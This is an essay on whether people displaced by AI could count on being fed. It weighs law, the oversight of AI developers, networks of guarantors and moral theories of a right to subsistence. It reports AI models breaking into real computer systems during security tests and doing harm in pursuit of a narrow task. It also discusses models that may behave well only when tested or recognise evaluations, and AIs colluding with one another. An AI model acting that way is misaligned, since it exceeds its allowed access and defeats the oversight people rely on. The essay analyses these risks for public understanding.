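Laws written for people may also work badly for AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an action may be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. For example, thousands of law-abiding AI firms could each buy a little farmland and together raise the price of bread beyond what Marta can afford. The paper also notes that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

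### Can anyone check?

Recent incidents suggest that training does not yet reliably produce machines that respect other people's property. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models broke into real computer systems on four occasions during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault would be dangerous in a machine whose task was to cut the cost of a welfare program.

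In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk probably was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." AGI would by definition not have the limits on ability that reassured them.

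Better tests may help, but nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether an AI would undermine human control. An AI that is kind only during tests would score as well as one that is always kind. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that companies' alignment scores are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models to do well on the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

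Outside reviewers also depend on the company for access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the speed of AI research rather than alignment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If people's food depended on an AI's values, they would need inspectors whose reports its developer could not veto or redact.

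### Many guarantors

Several governments, foundations and companies could each promise to support Marta, so that she would not starve if any one of them quit. The table's assumptions are that each guarantor can pay her full $10,000 if necessary and has an independent 5% chance of quitting permanently in any year.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone still pays after 50 years |
|---|---|
| One guarantor | 8% |
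| Five guarantors, with no replacements | 33% |
| Five guarantors, with anyone who quits replaced within a year | more than 99.9% |
| The same, plus a 1% chance each year that all five quit together | about 60% |

Replacing the guarantors who quit helps far more than starting with five, but someone has to recruit the replacements, and Marta has nothing to offer them. Even a small chance that all the guarantors fail together undoes much of the benefit. Five companies that run on the same AI model, or five governments that depend on the same chipmaker, are not really independent.

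Guarantors could also quit one after another. Suppose the five each pay $2,000 of Marta's $10,000, and each would lose $3,000 a year by refusing, counting penalties and the value they place on her life. If one quits, the other four keep paying, at $2,500 each. If a second quits, the remaining three would owe $3,333 each, which is more than refusing costs them, so they quit too. Guarantors could make this less likely by leaving deposits with one another that they forfeit if they stop paying.

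Collusion would defeat the deposits, because five guarantors who agreed to quit together could return them. A price-fixing cartel tends to break down because a member can win customers by charging less, but a guarantor that broke an agreement to stop feeding people would gain nothing and have to pay for the food. AIs might find it especially easy to collude. Millidge expects them to coordinate better than people do, and Salib and Goldstein warn that an AI with many copies of itself could upset the incentives that keep the peace. A reader commenting on Hanson's post argues that a law to protect people must also prevent power from becoming centralized, and hopes that many competing AIs would hold each other in check. Their rivalry would help Marta only if some of them gained by defending her, for example because other AIs preferred to deal with partners that keep their promises even to the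 weak.

### What a moral claim adds

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) presents morality as cooperation for mutual advantage, a theory that excludes people who can't contribute. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality." If machines made Marta's labor worthless and she owned nothing, the theory would seem to exclude her too. It also forbids people to improve their own position by making someone else's worse, but that rule exists to make cooperation acceptable, so it is unclear whether it would protect someone nobody needs to cooperate with.

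A follower of Gauthier could answer that people should agree on a subsistence floor now, while most of them still contribute and few know who will lose their wages first. This would be a good bargain for nearly everyone today, but a theory based on mutual advantage has trouble explaining why the winners should keep it after the losers have nothing left to give.

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue starts from need instead. He argues that nobody can fully enjoy any other right without enough food, clean water, clothing, shelter and basic health care. Someone who is starving can't make much use of free speech, and anyone who controls her food can make her give it up. He concludes that subsistence is a basic right, which brings duties not to deprive people of it, to protect them from others who would, and to help those who have lost it. The argument doesn't depend on Marta's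 usefulness, so automation doesn't change her claim.

Shue also holds that when people have a right to something, society should guarantee it against ordinary threats. On his view, people who agree that Marta must eat but create no institution to feed her have not done their duty. But people don't always receive what they are owed. Irene Grootboom had a constitutional right to housing and died in a shack. Reliable provision can also exist without a recognized duty, as when an owner feeds a pet horse every day but may never have asked whether he owes it anything.

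A moral claim could still affect who gets paid. People who believe they owe Marta a living will give up more to keep her alive than people who regard her income as a favor. Guarantors who share that belief also know what counts as a breach, so they can object to a cut before she goes hungry. Developers could train machines to act on the same belief. But the claim will keep Marta fed only if someone who can pay accepts it, and she can't force anyone to accept it.
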